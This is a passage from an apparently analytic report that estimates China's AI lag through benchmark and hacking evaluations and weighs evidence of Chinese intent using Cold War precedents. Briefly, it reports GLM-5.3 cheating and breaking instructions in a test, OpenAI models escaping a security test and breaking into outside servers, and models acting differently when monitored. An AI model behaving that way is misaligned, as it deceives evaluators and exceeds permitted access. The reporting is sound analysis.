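| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 is within five points of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests but trails by 14 to 17 on the last three. A developer that reported only tests like the first three would be telling the truth, but its readers would greatly underestimate the gap.

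The two software tests are the best evidence that V4 does better on familiar questions. It nearly keeps up on SWE-Bench Verified, which every developer knows, but falls well behind on PortBench, which no developer has seen. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also does badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. It may also be weaker at long, hard tasks of any kind.

Z.ai's model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, fits the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which implies a lag of two months at most. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench it scored 42 percent, well below even Opus 4.6. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 beat every other model in its tests except the two strongest American ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in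 *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but independent hacking tests that month also showed K3 further behind than Moonshot's reported scores implied.

### Turning points into months

CAISI measures capability in points, but most people remember the lag in months. The conversion depends on how fast the leader is improving:

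lag = gap in points ÷ points the leader gains per month

A gap of 460 points is a lag of 8 months if the leader gains 58 points a month, but 4 months if the leader gains 116. The difference in capability is the same in both cases, and the rival's model has 12 times lower odds of succeeding at a given task.

The leaders' actual pace was uneven. GPT-5 must have scored about 800, since CAISI treats V4 as its equal. Opus 4.6 scored 999 six months later, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 eleven weeks after that. The best American score rose by about 33 points a month at first and then by about 100. If V4 had scored 200 points higher, it would have matched Opus 4.6, and its lag would have been two and a half months instead of eight. The whole disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek amounts to those 200 points, or a threefold difference in odds. The statistical error in V4's score, 28 points, would change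 the lag by less than a month.

On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158, a gain of about one point a month. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so the pace since GPT-5.5 had been about 2.4 points a month. An 8-point gap would be a lag of more than eight months at the earlier pace and a little over three at the later one. A headline that China's lag had halved could therefore be true even if its models were no closer to the American ones in capability.

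Epoch AI reports the lag of open-weight models in both months and points, which guards against this mistake. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months and 7 points. For 2026 through the end of May, its figures were four months and 8 points.

The lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, using data from the research group METR. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they had been at the open models' level about 4.4 months earlier. Open models had been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would reach the closed models' current level in about 3.1 months. Mozilla reports the 4.4-month figure, but an official asking how soon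 a rival will have today's best American capability needs the 3.1-month figure.

### Hacking tests

Governments have tested hacking more thoroughly than any other capability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared V4 and GLM-5.2 with older American models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025.

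The low end comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the suite can do little to distinguish the best models from each other.

The high end comes from a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. The institute gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step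 or has lost track of a long task.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together the same month, before Moonshot had released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap between K3 and the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

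K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the tests the institutes could run. The other models' scores cover more tasks and more kinds of skill, so K3's score has a wider margin of error. Repeating the same test can also produce a different score. The joint assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, but CAISI had reported 21 percent two weeks earlier. That difference is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

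K3 looked better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to more than 40 percent. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, also found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks. At the end of 2025, every model publicly tested on one of Irregular's suites had scored zero. The leading closed models first solved some of its tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so that summer.

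Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, soon overtook K3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that in September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They write that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each.

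GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), although it completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the score the best closed models had reached on Epoch AI's hacking index 6 to 7 months earlier. The British institute had warned in July that the lag of 4 to 7 months it had found might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

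### Why the published lags differ

Most published estimates of how far Chinese models lag in 2026 fall between 2 and 8 months, and the testers often measured the same models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, a December analysis by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), both use indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results. Both compare each open model with the first closed model to reach its score.

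| Chinese model | Source of the figure | Test | Nearest American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | five fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | its own choice | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | UK AISI | short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
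| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | simulated network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | Fable 5.1 | 2.1 |

The measured gap depends most on the choice of test. CAISI puts V4 further behind than GLM-5.2, while the Artificial Analysis index puts GLM-5.2 further behind. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on nine public ones.

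Old tests also stop being useful for comparing models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one mathematics test, 98 percent to 95, though it was far weaker at hacking and software. SemiAnalysis therefore uses a different set of benchmarks for each period and scores every model as a share of that period's best result.

The choice of dates can change the estimated lag even when nobody disputes the scores. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released a model with the same score. Raschka's count had reached 93 days by December 3, because it keeps running until a better open model appears. But Moonshot had already released K3.1 Pro to users on October 23, as The Next Web reported at the time, and counting to that date gives 52 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 also depends on the date chosen. Mantell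 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, but Z.ai had announced the model in August. Measured at the model's release, the lag would have been about two months shorter.

The lag can also shift abruptly when a new model comes out, so averaging across models can mislead an analyst. DeepSeek's V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, whose lag Raschka puts at 130 days, a little over four months.

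The choice of reference model also matters, because a leading company's small models don't show when it first reached a given level. V4 scored 800 points, not far above the 749 of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released about five weeks earlier. Matching V4 to that model would wrongly put the lag at about a month.

Finally, several of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In the spring of 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same, because Chinese companies made the leading open models and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. But an open-weight lag based on Amazon's Ergo would not show how far behind China is. Ergo, an open-weight model released in December, was 175 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further back than the best Chinese open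 model.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI has not published PortBench, so outsiders can't check it, and a skeptic could say that V4's 8-month lag depends on a secret test. The public hacking benchmark shows just as wide a gap, although CAISI estimated V4's score there from only some of the tasks. *How far behind are open models?* provides better support. It compared private and public benchmarks and found a lag of at least 8 months on the private ones, without relying on CAISI's suite alone.

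Equal weighting is harder to defend. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of V4's score but is measured by a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. An analyst who cared only about science and mathematics would put V4 much closer to the leaders. CAISI fixed the suite in advance, which rules out choosing tests to get a desired answer but doesn't make the weights right for every purpose.

The test suite also changes between reports. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 lists no abstract reasoning test, so the drop in the estimated lag from 8 months for V4 to 6 for GLM-5.2 may partly reflect different tests. On PortBench, which both models took, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and V4 scored 44, a difference well within the margin of error.

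The item response formula assumes that each model has one level of capability and that a task is equally hard for all models, but real models are better at some subjects than others. V4 equals GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solves less than half as many hacking challenges, so a single odds ratio of 12 describes neither subject well. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. It also publishes the separate scores, and since July a separate scale for hacking, so readers interested in one subject can ignore the total.

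Another objection is that CAISI's tests may understate what Chinese models can do. CAISI runs every model in the same general-purpose software with the same token limit. For DeepSeek it used the settings the company recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. Matching that score rules out a gross error in the setup, but a science benchmark is a poor check of how well the setup works for tasks in which a model has to use tools for hours.

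Equal token allowances also leave out the difference in price. At advertised rates, a full run on the British institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so someone with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts with V4. Testers should allow equal tokens to compare the models' capability, and equal money to find out what an attacker could do with $1,000.

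CAISI is not neutral either, because its parent department also enforces the export controls. The strongest reply is that other testers can repeat much of its work. The British institute used its own tasks and also found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking.

### What the tests miss

A test shows what a model did for one tester, who may not have found the best way to use it. The British institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a short prompt from Z.ai, which contains no mathematics but tells the model how to lay out its answer. On a test where the best models score above 95 percent, losing that much would make a leading model look like one from the previous generation.

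Tests can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an evaluation by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. A tester who checks only the final answers would count such cheating as skill.

Developers may also remove a skill before release. According to The Next Web, Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. Outsiders who downloaded K3.1 Pro could measure only the 81, and they know about the 90.5 because Moonshot disclosed it. The reduced score was still far above the old one, so a test would have revealed most of the progress. A developer that removed more and disclosed less could lead outsiders to badly underestimate what it can build. The Chinese state,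 or anyone else with the missing material, might also be able to train the skill back in.

The largest omission is the models that developers have not released. On both sides there is a delay between finishing a model and releasing it, and the measured lag includes the difference between the two delays:

measured lag = true lag + rival's delay − leader's delay

If both companies delay their releases equally, the delays cancel. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. If a Chinese model appears four months after its American equal, and the American company held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for two weeks, the true lag is six and a half months. If the delays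 were reversed, the lag would be six weeks, and no test of the released models could tell the two cases apart.

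## Inferring intent from research papers and official plans

How fast China's AI program will grow depends partly on what its leaders want, which chip counts and benchmark scores don't show. The evidence of intent comes mostly from plans, speeches, research papers and interviews. American intelligence officers relied on the same kind of evidence in the early 1960s, when some concluded that the Soviet Union meant to win the Cold War with computers.

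### The Soviet cybernetics scare

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed it in 1948, and after Stalin's death Soviet scientists adopted it so eagerly that the word came to cover almost anything done with a computer. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American reaction in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009).

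In October 1961 the Soviet Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Soviet cyberneticians wanted to link regional computer centers into a national network that would manage the whole economy. The book appeared just in time for a Communist Party congress, where delegates adopted a new Party Program that listed cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism. An American reviewer of the book wondered whether Khrushchev had been thinking partly of cybernetics when he said he would "bury" the West.

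The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. John J. Ford, who led the agency's task force on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defense secretary's house on October 15, 1962. The briefing broke off when news arrived that the Soviets had missiles in Cuba. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a presidential adviser. He wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had no official position on the subject.

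During the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy of an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics." He wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running its industries in a radically new way, with "self-teaching computers" in control, and that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting the field.

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts look into it. Wiesner considered the idea of a cybernetics gap ridiculous, and his panel agreed. Kenneth Arrow, an economist on the panel, thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing for themselves. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who was also involved, later called the CIA's document a "fairy story." The panel's work ended after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, but the CIA's continued. In February 1964 its analysts reported that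 architects and engineers were designing the network's center, for which a site in Moscow had already been selected.

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in 1963, was supposed to design the network, but it had no building. Its staff worked in a few crowded rooms and had no computer until 1967, when they got a slow and unreliable Ural-14B and had to install it in a local high school. Their first network consisted of that machine and one in Leningrad. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results of the cybernetics program and could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

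Gerovitch concludes that the CIA's analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. The cyberneticians were campaigning for a reform, and the officials whose power it threatened delayed it with reviews and reorganizations until it failed. These officials were blocking the reform quietly and had little reason to publish articles against it, so an analyst who read more of the Soviet literature would have found more enthusiasm and become more alarmed.

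The Party Program complicates this explanation because it was official policy, but the Party had endorsed cybernetics without paying for the network. The Soviet defense ministry was building its own network, and the institute's economists asked to share it. The ministry's leaders refused, saying that they got all the money they asked for while the economists got nothing. Budget evidence would have shown which network Soviet leaders wanted.

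### What the CIA's analysts knew

The CIA's own reports were more cautious than the alarm they helped spread. The best-known figure from the scare, 350 Soviet computer centers, comes from the CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966). The analysts wrote only that these centers "might become nodes" in a national network, and that Soviet work on it was still at an early stage. Americans who attended a 1965 Soviet conference on automatic control came away thinking that most computer control in Soviet industry was still being planned or was in limited use.

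The analysts' count of centers had risen from 240 to 350 in a year, but that increase may overstate how fast the Soviets were building. According to a footnote, the 110 additional centers were "built or identified" during 1965, so some may have existed for years before the CIA noticed them. The analysts also reported that the Soviets had roughly doubled the number of their cybernetics institutes by creating six, but at least two of these, in Yerevan and Baku, were existing computer centers that had been reorganized.

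The analysts were unsure which centers would join the network, but they assumed it would be built. They wrote of the time "when it eventually is tied together," although nobody had shown that Soviet leaders would pay for it. They also counted new journals and conferences as signs of progress. According to Gerovitch, most of the computer centers had a single machine and no connection to any other, and in 1968 there were only nine computers in Lithuania.

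In *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, the CIA (1964) judged Soviet AI research about as advanced as American research and likely to progress at least as fast. Its analysts worked chiefly from open Soviet literature, including accounts of a 1962 conference in Moscow where about a thousand specialists debated whether a machine can think. Published papers are reasonable evidence about theory, and the Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians. But the analysts also predicted that once the theories were ready for use, Soviet engineers could probably build the equipment. A paper on pattern recognition doesn't show that factories can make the computers it requires. By 1966 the agency's analysts had recognized the problem and blamed Soviet weakness in computing on industrial production, not on a lack of scientific knowledge.

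### What Chinese leaders have put in writing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Many Americans believe that Beijing is racing to build it. A government is racing, in a sense that matters for an estimate, if it makes large sacrifices elsewhere to get AGI sooner. Merely wanting AGI, or wanting to be good at AI, is much more common.

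In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI through 2030. It called for China to reach a world-leading level overall by that year and have a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. It also set a goal that English translations usually render as becoming "the world's primary" center of AI innovation, but the Chinese phrase can mean "a major" center.

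The clearest official reference to AGI is similarly ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had just become popular.

Later statements by China's top leaders are mostly about using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should develop AI self-reliantly and with an emphasis on applications. That August the State Council launched the AI+ initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are over 70 percent adoption of AI-equipped devices and software agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) describes the second target as integrating AI across 90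 percent of the economy, which is a much bigger claim, since a country could put an AI assistant on nearly every phone and still have factories that hardly use AI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power. The increase shows that planners care more about AI than they did five years ago, but not what they want it for. A passage quoted by Yang Jianlei in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in a Party theory magazine, is more informative. It calls for expanding AI+ to support economic and social development and better governance, and it lists China's advantages as its data, its complete range of industries and its many possible uses for AI.

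Yang's article shows how easy it is to quote Chinese sources selectively. He describes AI as a tool of production, says that treating it as a kind of mind could lead to strategic misjudgment, and wants China to give up the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. But he also praises the "new whole-nation system," under which the state can concentrate resources on key technologies. American analysts could quote the article as proof either that China rejects the race to AGI or that it is organizing for one. Neither quotation would show what the leadership had decided, because Yang was one of three scholars the magazine's editors had invited to write.

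Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a center under China's industry ministry, wrote a newspaper essay, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), that could be misread in the same way. He argues that society can use AGI only if people can trace what it does and correct it. He doubts that safeguards added from outside will hold, because a model may behave differently when it has information about being monitored. The essay appeared in a series of personal reflections on science, so a headline saying that a Chinese ministry wants AGI, or opposes it, would misrepresent it.

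### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies have said publicly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was his company's goal and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was a certainty but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people.

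More recent statements concern AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea." Chinese companies now seem to the author to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, unless he was mainly promoting cloud computing.

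Treating these statements as Beijing's policy would repeat the mistake of 1962. But the comparison with the Soviet cyberneticians is imperfect because their institute could do almost nothing without the state, while Alibaba has its own revenue, data centers and competitive models. It has committed at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Chinese companies can therefore race toward AGI even if the leadership never decides to.

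Their progress depends partly on how much help the state gives them, and the money it has committed so far favors chips. The government's third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan of capital. The national AI fund, set up the next year, has about 60 billion, less than a fifth as much. These two funds are only part of the total, since local governments and state banks also spend on AI. Still, the two funds fit a policy of self-sufficiency better than a rush to build frontier AI, because a new chip industry takes many years to pay off.

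There is also little sign that the state has concentrated compute. Dozens of developers share the country's Ascend chips, and even the prominent DeepSeek has reportedly received only a tiny share. If Beijing were trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, it would probably move chips from weak developers to strong ones, but nobody has published evidence that it has done so on a large scale.

The spread of chips across China counts against a single state project, but it doesn't rule out a race among companies that the state tolerates and sometimes helps. American companies are plainly racing, even though the US government hasn't concentrated the country's compute either.

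### Adoption or a race?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in pursuit of AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also emphasizes Chinese leaders' interest in spreading AI through the economy.

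China's domestic problems give this reading some support. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, which makes robots attractive, and its leaders need new sources of growth after a long housing slump. VandeHei adds that the leaders want AI they can monitor and steer. In September 2026 the head of China's intelligence service publicly warned that AI could threaten "political security." A government that fears this may hesitate to build a system nobody can reliably control.

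But much of the evidence for Chan's reading would look the same if Beijing wanted AGI and couldn't get enough chips. A company that lacks chips has to make efficient models, and one that can't build the best model will try to profit from cheaper ones. Brookings itself attributes the companies' choices to both industry constraints and government priorities. Those choices are therefore weak evidence of what China would do if it had enough chips.

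In 2026 the constraint loosened enough to allow a partial test of China's intent. Washington was willing to license H200 chips, but Chinese regulators held up purchases. A million of these chips would have increased the compute available to Chinese companies by about a third. The regulators' decision is hard to reconcile with an all-out push to reach AGI in the next two or three years. It is compatible with a longer-term effort in which Beijing accepts weaker models now so that Washington can't cut off its chip supply later.

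William Hannas, a former CIA officer now at Georgetown University, and his colleagues make a serious case that China is pursuing AGI. In studies published since 2022, they have collected Chinese papers on many approaches to general AI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, they argued that a program to embed AI throughout the city could lead to AGI, because the AI would learn from everything it helped run. If they are right, China could pursue adoption and AGI together, and Chan's evidence could support both.

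Inferring intent from Chinese papers and plans raises the same questions as the CIA's work of the 1960s. Papers show that Chinese scientists are interested in an approach, and city plans show that local officials see some advantage in endorsing it. Neither shows that the approach works or that Beijing will pay to expand it. But Chinese scientists have modern computers and well-funded laboratories, so their plans are much more likely to produce results than those of the Soviet economists were.

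Others expect Beijing to start racing once its leaders understand what AGI could do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Party would then mount an all-out effort, helped by China's ability to build power plants quickly and to steal American research. That year, a US congressional commission recommended an American program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, said China was already racing toward AGI. American technology companies have used the race to argue for bigger defense budgets, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, but that doesn't make the claim false.

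Aschenbrenner predicts that Beijing will change its AI policy, so his argument is hard to refute with evidence about current policy. American agencies failed to foresee the Soviet missile buildup of the later 1960s, which is a reason to take his prediction seriously. But unless its advocates give a date, the prediction can't be disproved, however many years pass without a change.

### What changed in late 2026

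On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Some Chinese readers took "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing down.

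The journal's website had already carried the idea in July, when the commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) described loss of control as a real risk. The commentary discussed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped the limits of a security test and broke into another company's servers, and it blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. On November 27 the website repeated the warning about human survival in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). That item is a digest that refers readers to the longer article, so an analyst who counted it as another sign of alarm would be counting the same statement twice.

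VandeHei had written in September that China does not worry much about AI destroying humanity. The July commentary had already made that claim look too sweeping, and the *Qiushi* article makes it harder to defend. But concern about extinction doesn't tell us whether China is racing. Leaders who come to believe in an intelligence explosion might seek an agreement to prevent one, or decide they have to achieve one before the Americans do. The article's warning is better evidence that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously than that they have chosen a response.

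After meeting Xi on November 19, President Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs. Until both governments publish terms, the agreement suggests they are interested in guardrails but isn't evidence that either is showing restraint.

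Xi had sounded competitive in a July speech at an AI conference in Shanghai. He promoted open-source technology and presented China as the leader of a new global order for AI, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). Seeking influence over the rules and over which models the world uses is a kind of race, but a country can win it without building AGI first.

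### Weighing words against costs

A statement is useful evidence only if the rival would be much less likely to make it under some other intention. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rival is sprinting ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Beijing is sprinting to AGI at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. A Party journal then publishes a warning about powerful AI. If the analyst thinks such a warning is 50 percent likely from a sprinting government and 40 percent likely from any other, the odds rise by a quarter and the probability rises to 29 percent. Next, regulators hold up a million advanced chips. If that is 15 percent likely in a sprint and 45 percent likely otherwise, the odds fall by two thirds and the probability drops to 12 percent. These percentages are invented, but the difference between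 the two steps is realistic. A government can easily publish a warning whatever its policy, so the warning barely changes the estimate, while giving up something valuable reveals more about the government's priorities.

Analysts should therefore rank evidence by what it cost the rival, and note who was responsible for it.

| Evidence | Who is responsible | Cost to Beijing | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
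| Founders say they want AGI | company heads | almost none | companies are racing |
| *Qiushi* warns of an intelligence explosion | Party journal | low | officials take powerful AI seriously |
| AI+ adoption targets | State Council | moderate, since officials must try to meet them | adoption |
| Chip fund of 344 billion yuan | central government and state banks | high | self-sufficiency |
| H200 purchases held up | regulators | high, in lost computing power | no short sprint |

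Statements can be useful evidence even when they commit no resources. Founders' statements show where their companies will put new chips, and an official phrase that suddenly appears in many documents can be an early sign of a new policy. The speaker's rank matters. Xi's instruction to emphasize applications deserves more weight than Yang's article or Fan's essay, because Xi can turn it into budgets and promotions. Even Xi's words are weaker evidence than a budget, since leaders may speak for effect or to mislead.

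The absence of papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb. If China's best laboratories stopped publishing their methods and weights, that might mean the state had taken control of their work, or that they had decided to make more money, as many American companies did when they stopped publishing.

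### Testing for mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is especially dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, because analysts then use their own assumptions to judge which statements are important. An American who lives among people trying to build AGI may assume that any capable government must want it too. An American economist may assume that Beijing wants growth and will leave speculative technology alone. The more moderate assumption is no safer. The CIA's estimators made a similar mistake in the 1960s when they expected Soviet leaders to be satisfied with a modest deterrent.

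One test is to remove every step in the argument that assumes what a sensible government would do, then see whether the conclusion still holds. An analyst can then fill the gaps with motives that the rival's own leaders have expressed. For instance, analysts told CNA (*Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI*, 2026) that Xi's warning in July of a new "historical injustice" in AI draws on a familiar Chinese account of what the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. That fear gives Beijing a reason to compete that doesn't come from Silicon Valley. But it isn't specifically a reason to pursue AGI, because earlier technological revolutions rewarded countries that used new machines widely as well as those that invented them.

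Another test is to apply the argument to one's own country. In 2025, a Chinese analyst could have read the White House's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, and American founders' promises of superintelligence, and concluded that Washington was running a national AGI project. But private companies were doing most of the work and competing with one another. An American who rejects that conclusion about the United States needs better evidence than a plan and some interviews to reach it about China.

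### What would change the judgment

Evidence through early December 2026 suggests that Beijing mainly aims to spread AI through the economy on Chinese hardware, while several Chinese companies pursue AGI with limited state help. A short state-led sprint looks unlikely. It is much less certain whether Beijing would race if it had plenty of chips, because the only evidence so far is its reluctance to import H200s.

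An analyst who holds this view should write down in advance what would overturn it. The best single indicator would be one developer, or a group under state direction, gaining access to a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies, which is about 750,000 H100e at the current estimate. The largest cloud company may already have 600,000, but it spreads them over many customers and uses. Another sign would be a Chinese training site comparable to Colossus 2, which is about ten times the size of the largest known Chinese sites. A third would be a decision to import every advanced chip that Washington will sell and give the best developers priority, which would reverse the choice regulators made in the spring.

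Another five-year plan with more mentions of AI, a founder's promise of AGI by a certain year, or a new institute with "general intelligence" in its name would make news, but these events should change the judgment less than they will seem to. The Soviet Union produced the equivalents of all three while its network designers were waiting for a computer. If by the end of 2027 Chinese factories are making far more chips and the state still leaves those chips spread among dozens of developers, that would support Chan's reading much more strongly than anything available now.

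## Detecting bluff and concealment

A rival can lead outside analysts to overestimate its AI program by claiming chips or models it doesn't have, or to underestimate it by hiding some that it does have. An analyst who knows only that the rival is lying therefore can't tell whether to lower the estimate or raise it.

### Soviet missiles and Soviet germs

Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages when his army had only a handful of ICBM launchers in the field. The September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate traced Soviet claims of greater striking power mainly to the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, which were real and numerous. The bluff lasted for several years partly because the missile tests and Sputnik were real, and until satellite photographs came in, nobody in Washington could prove that a large force had not followed. The boasts also backfired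 by helping persuade Americans to build a much larger missile force.

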